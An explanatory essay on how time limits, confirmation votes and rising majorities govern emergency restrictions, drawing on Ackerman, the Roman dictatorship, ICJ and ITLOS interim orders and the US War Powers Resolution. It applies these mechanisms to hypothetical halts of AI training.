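# Time Limits, Confirmation Votes and Rising Majorities for Emergency Restrictions, with Their Use for Halts of AI Training

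## The parts of a time-limited emergency restriction

An emergency restriction limits what people, firms or states may do, and an authority imposes it faster and on less evidence than normal rules allow. Examples include a curfew after a bombing and a ban on flights from a country with a new disease. Because the initial evidence is limited, many legal systems make such measures temporary. An official may act alone and at once, but the measure lapses after a short time unless a body with more authority, usually a parliament or a council, approves it. Versions of this arrangement exist in national constitutions and war powers laws. International courts have a similar tool in provisional measures, which are orders that protect the parties' rights until the case is decided. World trade law has safeguards, which let a government temporarily restrict imports when a surge of them injures a domestic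 industry. The same arrangement could govern a halt of AI training, meaning an order or commitment to stop for a time either one training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce or further develop an AI model) or a whole class of runs.

### The two errors

An authority deciding under uncertainty can restrict something safe, which is a false alarm, or permit something dangerous, which is a miss. Requiring more proof before acting reduces false alarms but increases misses. Better evidence would reduce both, but it takes time to gather, and sometimes the clearest evidence of a danger is the damage it causes.

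Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed. In the passage that the blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces, they warn that early action can entrench interventions that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the same dilemma, names a different drawback of early action, lost innovation. A halt that stops a harmless training run wastes the company's time and deprives the public of the model's benefits. If the halt has no end date, these losses can continue after people have forgotten why it began.

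Such forgetting does happen. A US Senate committee that went through the federal code in the 1970s found four obsolete proclamations of emergency still in effect, according to the history site Bunk. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay on how democracies should respond to terrorist attacks, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman warned that emergency measures tend to outlive the need for them. He argued that a governing party has a motive to prolong them, because it can campaign on the emergency and tell voters that this is no time to change leaders.

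In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson argues that emergencies drag on more because of how constitutions are drafted than because of politicians. Constitutions set out who may declare an emergency, when and how, but are vague about how it ends, which creates what Johnson calls an "exit problem". France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and kept renewing it for two years. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Johnson picked both countries as examples of failure, so they don't show how often emergencies end on time, but they do show that a short first term does not guarantee a short emergency.

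A time limit, where it holds, puts a ceiling on the cost of a false alarm, and that changes how much evidence an authority needs before it acts. Some invented figures make the point. Suppose that a miss would do 1,000 units of harm and that each week of needless restriction costs 10 units. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is dangerous and *T* the length of the restriction in weeks. An authority that compares expected costs should restrict when

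*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10 × *T*

The condition holds once *p* passes about 2% for a two-week order, about 34% for a one-year order, and about 84% for a ten-year order. Evidence that is far too weak to support a permanent ban can therefore still support a two-week pause.

The sum overstates the benefit of short orders. It assumes that a two-week order prevents the whole harm, when an order that simply lapses may only postpone the harm by two weeks. A short restriction is worthwhile mainly if somebody uses the time to run tests, repair the fault or put the question to people who can decide it on a fuller record. The sum also treats every week as equally burdensome, but a company that can absorb a fortnight's delay could still lose its staff and investors over a year. Similarly, Ackerman argues that six months or a year of detention without trial disrupts a life far more than a week or a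 month does, though some people may think the wrong, once done, gets no worse with time.

### From trigger to default

An invented example helps distinguish the steps. Suppose a council of 35 member states, each with one vote, governs an international AI agency, and a director runs it from day to day. This morning the director ordered one company to halt one training run, based on test results that the company disputes and that nobody has had time to repeat.

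No such body exists. The council, its director and the company are invented so that votes and days can be counted. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN does have a scientific panel on AI and a forum for talks between governments. Regroup Playbook's newsletter essay *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries backed a declaration that favoured building on existing mechanisms while exploring whether AI needs a new institution. States also haven't settled who would have the power to enforce common rules, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

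The director's order begins with a trigger, the fact or finding that permits an emergency restriction to start. Whoever drafts the treaty or statute writes the trigger in advance, and the official invoking it must find that the situation meets it. Some triggers are events that outsiders can check, such as an armed attack, while others are judgments, such as a finding that there are "reasonable grounds" to fear serious harm. The wording largely determines the trade-off between the two errors before any emergency arises. The director could hardly have acted this morning if the agency's treaty required proof that a model had already caused injury, but could stop almost any run if it required only a suspicion.

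The next part is the first order, which one official or a small body issues alone. Acting alone is faster, and the power to do so need last only as long as speed requires it. Ackerman would let a president or prime minister act alone for up to a week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks if it is not, because that gives members enough time to convene and consider the matter.

The order must also specify exactly what has to stop, and an order written in haste can be much wider than its purpose. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The directive restricted the use of finished models, not training, but Biometric Update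 notes that it raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it. The director's halt would raise the same questions.

Review can come through a confirmation vote, in which a measure already in force ends unless the voting body approves it by a deadline. That body should have more legitimacy than the official who acted. In the invented case it is the council. Some laws instead use a disapproval vote, in which the measure continues unless the body votes to end it. The two rules can give opposite results with the same voters. Suppose either kind of motion needs a majority of all 35 members, which is 18 votes, and 17 states support the director's halt, 17 oppose it and one stays away. Neither side has 18 votes, so the halt ends if the treaty requires confirmation and continues if the treaty provides only for disapproval.

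A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone acts to extend it, so even a halt that the council has confirmed has an expiry date. At the confirmation deadline, the council asks whether the director was right to act, given what the director knew. By the expiry date, the testers should have learned more, and the members can ask whether the danger is still there. Anyone who wants the halt to continue must gather the votes to extend it.

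Renewing the restriction usually takes another vote by the same body. The law may require only the simple majority that confirmed the measure, or it may require a supermajority, a set share of votes above one half, such as 60% or three quarters. Ackerman proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each renewal needs a larger majority than the last. A higher threshold shrinks the blocking minority, the smallest group of members whose refusal defeats a proposal. If renewing the halt took three quarters of the 35 members, the motion would need 27 votes, and nine states could defeat it by voting no or being absent.

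Some regimes add a cap on the measure's total duration, including renewals, which the deciding body cannot vote to lift. Drafters set the cap in advance for all cases, without knowing how any one emergency will go. It prevents endless renewal, but it also means that a halt must end on its last permitted day even if the danger is as great as it was at the start, unless a permanent rule made through ordinary procedures is in place by then.

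The last element is the default, which applies if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree. Every step of the restriction has a default, not only the last. Under a confirmation vote or a sunset clause, the restriction ends by default, whereas under a disapproval vote it stays. The drafters also have to say what the company may do once the last extension has run out. It might resume the training run without conditions, resume it under conditions, or have to apply for permission.

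A legislature can also undermine default expiry by making emergency powers permanent. Johnson recounts that when the French emergency was about to expire in 2017, Parliament wrote several of its powers into permanent law, including restrictions on movement without a warrant and the forced closure of religious establishments, so much of what the emergency had allowed continued after it ended on schedule.

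### The Roman dictatorship

Ackerman calls the Roman Republic the "first great experiment with states of emergency", and its emergency system had very few parts. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief magistrates, who served for one year, appoint a dictator. The consuls sometimes acted jointly and sometimes drew lots for the task, but a consul could never appoint himself. A consul who agreed that there was an emergency was therefore putting someone else above himself, so he had good reason to resist the proposal unless the need was real.

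The dictator held vast military and police powers for six months at most, and nobody could renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money, could not sit as a judge in civil cases (though he had the power of life and death), and had no authority to start an offensive war. In Ackerman's account, about ninety men held the office in three hundred years, and none of them broke the six-month rule or used his powers to name another dictator when his own term was up.

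In terms of the steps above, the Roman procedure had a trigger that depended on judgment, an appointment in place of a first order, and an expiry date that was also the cap on its total length. It had no renewal and, by Ackerman's account, no later confirmation vote, so nearly all of its safeguards were in the appointment and the time limit.

Rome's six-month limit on dictators may have mattered less than the custom of resigning once the task was done. The historian Mark Wilson re-examined the office in his 2021 book *Dictator*. *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries*, from his publisher, University of Michigan Press, gives a count of at least 85 uses, close to Ackerman's. Wilson is sceptical of the six-month term. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 36.34*, a speaker tells his fellow Romans that their fathers never appointed a dictator for longer than six months,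 but Dio wrote centuries after the events, and the speaker is arguing a case about the general Pompey. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* of *Dictator* (2022), Wilson allows that such a limit may have bound the first dictators, but thinks it fell out of use when they set the example of resigning as soon as they had finished the task. Some later dictators did stay longer than six months, but of the 66 cases the reviewer mentions, only one involved a dictator who tried to hold on beyond his mandate.

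Díaz Fernández (2023), in his review *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, explains that if Wilson is right, a dictator's term depended on how long the need lasted. He would have resigned because of custom and the trust that Senate, consul and people had placed in him, probably without a statute requiring it. Julius Caesar broke that trust, and the dictatorship ended with him. On this reading, Rome is poor evidence for Ackerman's claim that a fixed, non-renewable term will enforce itself. But this corrects Ackerman only on the length of office, and he puts at least as much weight on the rule against self-appointment.

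Ackerman does not propose copying the Roman model, for reasons unrelated to its six-month limit. Rome had a rotating group of aristocrats who held executive power for very short terms, whereas modern democracies have career politicians, and voters choose the most seasoned of them to lead. He writes that it would be odd to replace such a leader with a temporary dictator at the worst moment of a crisis, and that a country with a Churchill should keep him. But he shares the Roman worry that officials with access to extraordinary powers will declare too many emergencies. A Roman consul lost authority by declaring an emergency, while a modern president gains it. So would the director of the invented agency, who took control of a company's training run this morning by signing an order. Ackerman therefore leaves the leader in place and has the legislature end the emergency, through votes that the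 leader has to keep winning.

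## Interim court orders that hold things still during a case

Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency ends unless the legislature keeps voting to extend it. International courts also impose restrictions quickly and on limited evidence, but their orders continue by default. An order telling a state to stop doing something normally stays in place until the court decides the case, which can take years, and the judges never have to vote to renew it.

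The best known of these courts is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, where fifteen judges hear disputes between states. Article 41 of its governing treaty, the Statute, lets the court indicate provisional measures to preserve either party's rights. A judgment does little good if one side has already destroyed what the two were fighting over, so the judges may tell both sides to leave it alone until they decide the case.

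### What an applicant must show in The Hague

On 11 November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), alleging that Myanmar's armed forces had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during "clearance operations" in 2016 and 2017. The same filing asked for provisional measures. The judges heard both sides a month later and issued an order on 23 January 2020, 73 days after the request. ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) applies four tests, each with a low standard of proof.

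The judges first consider jurisdiction, because the ICJ can judge only states that have accepted its authority, often through a clause in a treaty. At the interim stage the applicant doesn't have to prove that acceptance. It need only rely on provisions that appear "prima facie", on a first look, to give the court a basis for hearing the case. The Gambia relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes about that treaty to the ICJ. Myanmar replied that no real dispute existed. It argued that The Gambia was a "proxy" for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states, and that a diplomatic note The Gambia had sent a month before suing did not call for an answer. The judges held that The Gambia had sued in its own name, whatever support it had, and that any party to the convention may act against another because all parties share an interest in preventing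 genocide. They left the full argument about jurisdiction for later and rejected Myanmar's objections in 2022.

Some requests fail even this test. In 2025 Sudan asked for measures against the United Arab Emirates, which it accused of complicity in genocide in Darfur. The Emirates had opted out of Article IX when they joined the convention, so in May 2025 the court refused the request and removed the case from its list.

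The judges then ask whether the rights the applicant wants to protect are plausible. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and Myanmar argued that the claim was plausible only if such intent was plausibly the *only* inference the evidence allowed. The Gambia answered that this would mean deciding the case in advance. The judges sided with The Gambia and made no finding about intent. They relied on material not yet tested in court: Myanmar's concession at the hearing that its forces might have used disproportionate force in some cases, a UN General Assembly resolution, and reports by a UN fact-finding mission that saw reasonable grounds for inferring genocidal intent.

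The standard was far higher at the end of the case. The law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the evidence had to be "fully conclusive" and genocidal intent had to be the "only reasonable inference" from it, a stricter form of the test that Myanmar had wanted in 2020. On 19 November 2026 the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The six dissenters thought that the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations. The judges had been unanimous in the 2020 order, after ten weeks, but they divided over the judgment seven years later, even though they then also had witness statements and satellite images.

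The plausibility test has become harder to pass since the court introduced it in 2009. According to the journal article *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*, the judges at first asked only whether the rights might exist in law. They now also ask whether the other state's conduct might breach those rights, so the applicant needs some evidence about that conduct when evidence is scarcest.

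Each measure must also be linked to the rights at stake. In the Myanmar case, the judges thought this link was obvious for the requests to prevent genocidal acts and to preserve evidence. They saw no need to grant The Gambia's last request, that Myanmar admit UN investigators. Requiring such a link guards against the fault in the US directive of June 2026, which was meant to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreigners but in practice took them away from every user.

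Finally, the applicant must show urgency, meaning a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. The risk is imminent if the harm could "occur at any moment" before the final decision. Myanmar said that it was already working to bring displaced Rohingya home and that an order might reignite an armed conflict, but the judges still ordered measures. The final decision may be years away, and the longer it takes, the easier this test is to pass.

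Some requests do fail for lack of urgency, though. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an Unfortunate Invention* cites two refusals from 2024. Nicaragua had asked for measures against Germany over its support for Israel, and Mexico had asked for measures against Ecuador after Ecuadorian police raided the Mexican embassy in Quito. In an opinion on Mexico's request, published by the ICJ (2024), one judge agreed that an applicant must meet all the conditions, but warned against treating one unmet condition as always enough for a refusal. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, an article from Columbia University's journal of transnational law, criticises the court for discussing only a few of the conditions in three recent refusals. An applicant who gets such a refusal can't tell whether a better-documented request would succeed. A refusal doesn't end the lawsuit. Nicaragua's case was still going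 in September 2026, when Germany asked the judges to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction, as AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reported.

### Orders made before the tribunal exists

Disputes about fishing, pollution and the seabed can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, which was set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 290 of the convention allows provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, whereas Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute mentions only the parties' rights. An applicant to ITLOS can therefore ask for an order to protect something that neither side owns, such as a stock of fish. As at the ICJ, the judges need only find jurisdiction on a first look, and in 2015 a chamber of the tribunal also adopted the ICJ's plausibility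 test.

Many states have never chosen a court for disputes under the convention, so their disputes go to arbitration. Appointing the arbitrators can take months, and until then there is no tribunal to order anything. Article 290(5) covers this period. The applicant asks the other side to agree to interim measures, or at least to a court that could order them. If they haven't agreed on a court after two weeks, the applicant can go to ITLOS, whose judges consider whether the future arbitral tribunal would appear to have jurisdiction and whether the matter is too urgent to wait for it.

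Once the arbitrators are in place, they may modify, revoke or affirm the order. This resembles a confirmation vote, because a body with a better claim to decide reviews a fast decision. But the order stays in force if the arbitrators do nothing, so the rule works as a disapproval vote.

### Four requests to stop risky work

Australia and New Zealand used this route in 1999 against Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The three countries shared the catch through a commission, and their last agreed annual quotas were 5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand. According to the legal scholar Serdy, Japan began exceeding its quota in 1998 without its partners' agreement. Japan said it needed the extra fishing to learn whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand asked Japan to accept interim measures on 15 July 1999. They filed in Hamburg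 on 30 July, after the two-week wait, and obtained an order on 27 August.

All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history, but they disagreed about how the experiment would affect it. Judge Laing wrote in an opinion (ITLOS, 1999) that eminent scientists had taken opposite positions on several critical issues, from the death rate of young fish to whether one country should run such an experiment alone. In the order, *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (ITLOS, 1999), the judges admitted that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence but acted anyway, reasoning that the parties should proceed with "prudence and caution".

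The judges ordered each country to keep within its last agreed quota. They allowed experimental fishing only if the other countries consented or if the catch counted against that quota, and they took Japan's experimental catch of 1999 into account in working out its totals. The quota measure passed by 18 votes to four. Judge Warioba, one of the four, thought the tribunal could not fix catch levels on such inconclusive science.

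Japan mainly argued that the experiment was necessary for a more reliable estimate of the stock's chances of recovery, so stopping the fishing would also stop research that might show whether the restriction was needed. A halt of AI training has the same drawback, because developers learn some things about a model only by training it. Japan also proposed a six-month deadline for negotiations, after which a panel of independent scientists would settle any remaining disputes. The judges told the parties to resume negotiations without delay, but set no deadline and appointed no panel.

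The order lasted a little over eleven months. In August 2000 the arbitral tribunal, by then fully appointed, decided by four votes to one that it had no jurisdiction, because the three countries' own tuna treaty kept their disputes out of compulsory arbitration, and it revoked the measures. Japan had already made this argument in Hamburg, but the judges there rejected it after a preliminary review. Their order therefore restrained Japan's fishing in a case that the tribunal had no power to hear.

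In the MOX Plant case of 2001, Ireland failed to get an order stopping the United Kingdom from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). Ireland argued that the step would be hard to undo once plutonium had entered the plant. The British government said it would export no fuel from the plant before the summer of 2002. On 3 December 2001 the judges found that the situation was not urgent enough to justify the measures Ireland wanted in the short time before the arbitrators sat. They ordered the two governments to exchange information and work out how to prevent pollution, and the plant started up later that month.

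Ireland lost largely because the ITLOS judges considered such a short period. The ICJ asks whether harm could occur before a judgment that is years away. When ITLOS rules in place of arbitrators who are not yet appointed, it looks mainly at the months until they can take over, so a danger that builds slowly can be urgent enough for the ICJ but not for ITLOS. Ireland argued that the irreversible step fell inside that period even if the pollution came later, but the judges did not accept this as a reason to stop the plant. Two years later, ITLOS read the rule a little more generously, noting that measures may remain in force after the arbitrators are appointed.

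In the Land Reclamation case of 2003, Malaysia asked ITLOS to suspend Singapore's land reclamation in and around the strait between them, fearing damage to its own waters. The judges let the work continue but ordered the two governments to have a group of independent experts study the effects and propose remedies within a year. Meanwhile, Singapore was not to build in ways that might cause irreparable harm, and it had to take the experts' reports into account. The experts finished in 2004 and the governments settled in 2005. The judges had set a deadline for the study but not for the restriction on building. This worked in part because Singapore could change its designs during construction, which the operator of an AI training run cannot always do.

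A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) came closest to halting technical work in 2015, when Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana disputed a maritime boundary that ran through an oil-bearing stretch of seabed. Côte d'Ivoire wanted all of Ghana's oil activity in the disputed area to stop. The chamber barred new drilling because drilling alters the seabed permanently and no payment could restore it. It let work continue where drilling had already taken place, because a full stop would have cost Ghana and its contractors a great deal of money, and idle equipment could deteriorate and pollute the sea. Anyone who halts AI training would face the same choice between stopping all training runs and letting those already under way continue.

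The bar on new wells lasted about two years and five months, until the judgment in September 2017. The chamber drew a boundary close to the one Ghana had argued for, so Ghana had mostly been waiting to drill in its own waters. The order was therefore largely a false alarm, and Côte d'Ivoire paid nothing for it.

### No date on the order

The judges in The Hague may revoke or modify an order if the situation changes, but the court's Rules do not require them to review it by any set date. The order against Myanmar had no expiry date. It required Myanmar to report after four months and then every six months until the case ended, which The Irish Times' *Top UN court orders Myanmar to take urgent steps to protect Rohingya* likened to a bail condition. IIMM's *ICJ*, a case history kept by UN investigators for Myanmar, lists the later steps in the case. The court ruled on the objections to jurisdiction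 in 2022. Myanmar got three extra months for its first written defence, in 2023, and an extra week for its last, in December 2024. The hearings on the merits took place in January 2026 and the judgment came that November, so the order ran for almost six years and ten months.

With the previous section's invented figures, where a miss did 1,000 units of harm and each week of needless restriction did 10, an open-ended order that lasted 356 weeks would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeded about 78%. The judges in 2020 had asked only whether the claim was plausible. But the order against Myanmar surely did far less than 10 units of harm a week, because it mostly told Myanmar not to do what the Genocide Convention already forbade. At one unit a week, the threshold falls to about 26%. An open-ended order is easier to defend when the restricted party had no right to do what the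 order forbids. Ghana's drilling was a lawful business that lost money while it waited, and a halted training run would be in much the same position.

In US federal courts, under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side only if the applicant swears to specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can respond. The applicant's lawyer must also describe in writing any efforts to give notice, or explain why the judge should not require it. The judge must record the date and hour of the order, the injury, and why the order could not wait.

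The order lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The judge can do so once for a similar period, for good cause and with written reasons, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. That party can also ask the court to dissolve the order on two days' notice. Private applicants normally have to post a bond, which the court can use to compensate anyone it wrongly restrained. Neither Japan nor Ghana had anything comparable.

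To keep the restriction beyond that period, the applicant has to win a preliminary injunction at a hearing where both sides appear. The applicant must meet a higher standard, showing that it is likely to succeed at trial and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. This hearing partly serves as a confirmation vote, although the same judge usually decides both times. A preliminary injunction has no fixed time limit and can last until the end of the trial, as an ICJ order does. US procedure therefore sets a strict time limit only while the court has heard just one side. The ICJ normally hears both sides first, which is a fair reason for it to allow longer orders, but hardly a reason to allow seven years without a scheduled review.

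### Whether states obey

Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether the ICJ's provisional measures were binding, until the court settled the point in the LaGrand case. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate. In March 1999, a day after Germany's request, the ICJ told the United States to do everything it could to keep the surviving brother, Walter LaGrand, alive during the case. Arizona executed him the same day. In June 2001 the court ruled that its provisional measures are legally binding and that the United States had breached this one. States before ITLOS did not face this uncertainty, because Article 290 requires them to comply promptly with the tribunal's measures.

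States did not generally comply after the ruling. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) estimates that states have failed to comply with the substance of ICJ measures in around half of all cases since 2001, but they have always obeyed orders to file a report on compliance. A 2024 Leiden University thesis examined whether LaGrand made a difference, using a dataset, *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ*, that covers orders from May 1947 to the end of 2023. An overall rate hides important differences, because a state that never meant to do the forbidden thing counts as compliant, and a state may obey one measure in an order while breaking another. Still, a rate near one half gives little reason to assume that a state will stop something important because judges tell it to.

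The clearest failure is the order against Russia. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the court ordered it by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations, and Russia carried on. The ICJ cannot enforce its orders. It can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes that it rarely does, and Russia has a veto there. In February 2024 the judges decided that they had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself violated the Genocide Convention. As in the tuna case, the restriction rested on a preliminary finding of jurisdiction that a later ruling rejected, but this time the restricted state had never complied.

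The orders on Gaza raised the different problem of what exactly Israel had to stop. In January 2024 the court told Israel to prevent genocidal acts, let in humanitarian aid, punish incitement and preserve evidence. South Africa, which had brought the case, had also asked for an end to the military campaign, but the judges did not order one. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Court order* suggests that they accepted Israel's argument that it needed to defend itself against Hamas, a group outside the court's jurisdiction. On 24 May, two weeks after South Africa made a further request, the court ordered a halt to the offensive in Rafah. The order also described operations that "may inflict" on Palestinians conditions of life that could destroy them as a group. Judge Tladi read it as a plain order to stop, while other judges thought Israel had to stop only operations with that effect.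 An Israeli spokesperson said the country's actions would continue, according to India Today's *International Court of Justice orders Israel to halt assault on Gaza's Rafah*.

Myanmar had a perfect reporting record, but this proved little about its compliance. Its reports were not public, and the court did not find that Myanmar had broken the 2020 order to preserve evidence until the judgment of November 2026, as both IIMM and Akin record. By then evidence could have been missing for years. The court amended Article 78 of its Rules on 17 December 2025 and has published the parties' compliance reports since 2 February 2026, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). Publication will not stop a government that is willing to defy the court openly, but it lets victims and other states dispute a false report while the order is still in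 force.

Ghana obeyed the order, as the chamber found in its 2017 judgment. It had reasons to obey that Russia lacked, since it wanted an undisputed title to the oil and could keep using its existing wells. The order was also much easier to check than the one on Rafah, because compliance depended on whether a rig was drilling a new well in the disputed area.

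## Votes that must confirm a measure before a deadline

Some laws require a confirmation vote by a set date, unlike an interim order of the International Court of Justice, which continues until the judges end it. The best known is the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, which has been in use for more than fifty years. It governs the president's use of armed force, not a restriction on the public, but it follows the same steps as an emergency restriction. Presidents of both parties have continued military operations after its deadline passed.

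### The 60-day clock

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in October 1973, after years of escalation in Vietnam without its clear approval. President Nixon vetoed the resolution, and in November two thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto. The resolution is a binding statute despite its name.

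Section 4(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Section 5(b) then gives the president 60 days to end the operation, unless Congress declares war or passes a specific authorisation. The 60 days run from the day the president files the report or the day it was due, whichever comes first, so failing to file does not delay the deadline. The president can extend the deadline by up to 30 days, but only by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

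*Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) gives the dates for the latest war. US forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and President Trump filed his report on 2 March, so the deadline was 1 May. The extension would have moved it to 31 May, but Trump does not appear to have used it.

Section 5(b) works as a confirmation vote, because the operation must end if Congress does nothing by the deadline. Section 5(c), as Congress wrote it, added a disapproval vote that Congress could use at any time, even in the first week. It let Congress order the forces home by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

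### How *Chadha* changed the vote

Ten years later the Supreme Court upset this arrangement in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, but immigration officials let him stay. The House of Representatives overruled them in 1975 under a law that let either chamber cancel such decisions on its own. On 23 June 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Court held that this "legislative veto" was unconstitutional. Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only if both chambers pass the same text and present it to the president, who may veto it. Justice White warned in dissent that the reasoning would invalidate nearly 200 other provisions, including the one in the War Powers Resolution.

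A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never reaches the president, so most lawyers concluded that section 5(c) was invalid too. Congress responded by creating a fast procedure for joint resolutions ordering a withdrawal, but the president can veto these. Congress can therefore authorise a war by majority, but it needs two thirds of each chamber to stop one that the president wants to continue. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), by former government lawyers Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane, calls this a complete inversion of the Constitution's rule.

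Section 5(c) as written required 51 senators and 218 representatives, if every member voted, while overriding a veto takes 67 and 290. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore continue a war that the other 66 senators and the entire House want to end. Something like this happened in 2019, when Congress passed a joint resolution to end US support for the Saudi war in Yemen. The Senate passed it 54 to 46, Trump vetoed it, and the Senate's attempt to override him got 53 votes.

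The National Emergencies Act of 1976 grew out of a Senate inquiry that found four obsolete emergencies still in effect. A president who declares an emergency under the Act can use special powers in other statutes. Congress could originally end the emergency by concurrent resolution, but in 1985 it substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renew routinely and need no vote to do so.

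In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency so that he could spend military construction money on a wall along the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two thirds. Under the 1976 rule the emergency would have ended with the Senate vote. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed it.

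The Act also gives members a right to a prompt vote, but a majority can take that away too. A House committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution that would end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergency Trump had used to justify new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Opponents of the tariffs could no longer force a vote in the House that year.

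### Denying the hostilities and dividing them up

*Chadha* did not affect the 60-day clock, which ends an operation without any vote. But the clock applies only to "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The House committee that drafted the statute meant the word broadly, to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the executive read the word more narrowly, to mean a situation in which US units are actively exchanging fire with an enemy. Most ways around the deadline depend on the difference between these two readings.

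A president can deny that an operation amounts to hostilities. US aircraft began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011 as part of an international campaign that NATO soon took over, and the campaign continued until the end of October, though the 60 days ended in May. The Obama administration had reported the operation to Congress at the start. It then argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, US forces faced little danger, the risk of escalation was low, and the strikes were modest. According to Just Security, this position went against the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions inside the government. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the operations were hostilities, but it never became law.

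The second Trump administration used a similar argument for its bombing of boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, which it said were carrying drugs. It reported the first strike, of 2 September 2025, but in November, after the 60 days had ended, an unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American, so there were no hostilities. Bridgeman and Finucane reply that the administration's only ground for reporting the strike in September was that it counted as hostilities, and that the later strikes were of the same kind. The argument also has the odd consequence that a president could bomb with drones indefinitely without a vote, provided the other side could not endanger US troops.

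Another method is to divide one conflict into several. In 1987 and 1988, during the Tanker War, US warships protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf fought repeatedly with Iranian forces. The Reagan administration treated each clash as a separate event, sometimes telling Congress that it considered the matter closed. Each new clash led to a new report and a new 60-day limit, so the limit never expired, even though the fighting went on for at least ten months. When Iran later sued over US attacks on its oil platforms, the United States asked the International Court of Justice to judge its use of force in light of the whole "recurring pattern of attacks", although it had described the same clashes to Congress as separate events.

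President Biden also separately reported each round of his air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, including those of 2023 and 2024. For the campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, his administration relied partly on a 1980 Justice Department opinion, which suggests that a president does not "introduce" forces into hostilities when they merely defend themselves. At an expert session summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Finucane said that this argument fitted neither the law nor the facts of the Houthi campaign.

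### Declaring the Iran war over

The war with Iran produced a third method. The United States and Iran had observed a ceasefire since 7 April 2026. On 30 April, the day before the deadline, the Senate rejected a resolution to end the war by 47 votes to 50, according to the news site Common Dreams. The same day, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire, according to the magazine Reason (2026). On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

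The ceasefire came 36 days after the report of 2 March. If it only paused the 60-day clock, Trump had 24 days left when fighting resumed. If it ended the hostilities, he had a new 60 days.

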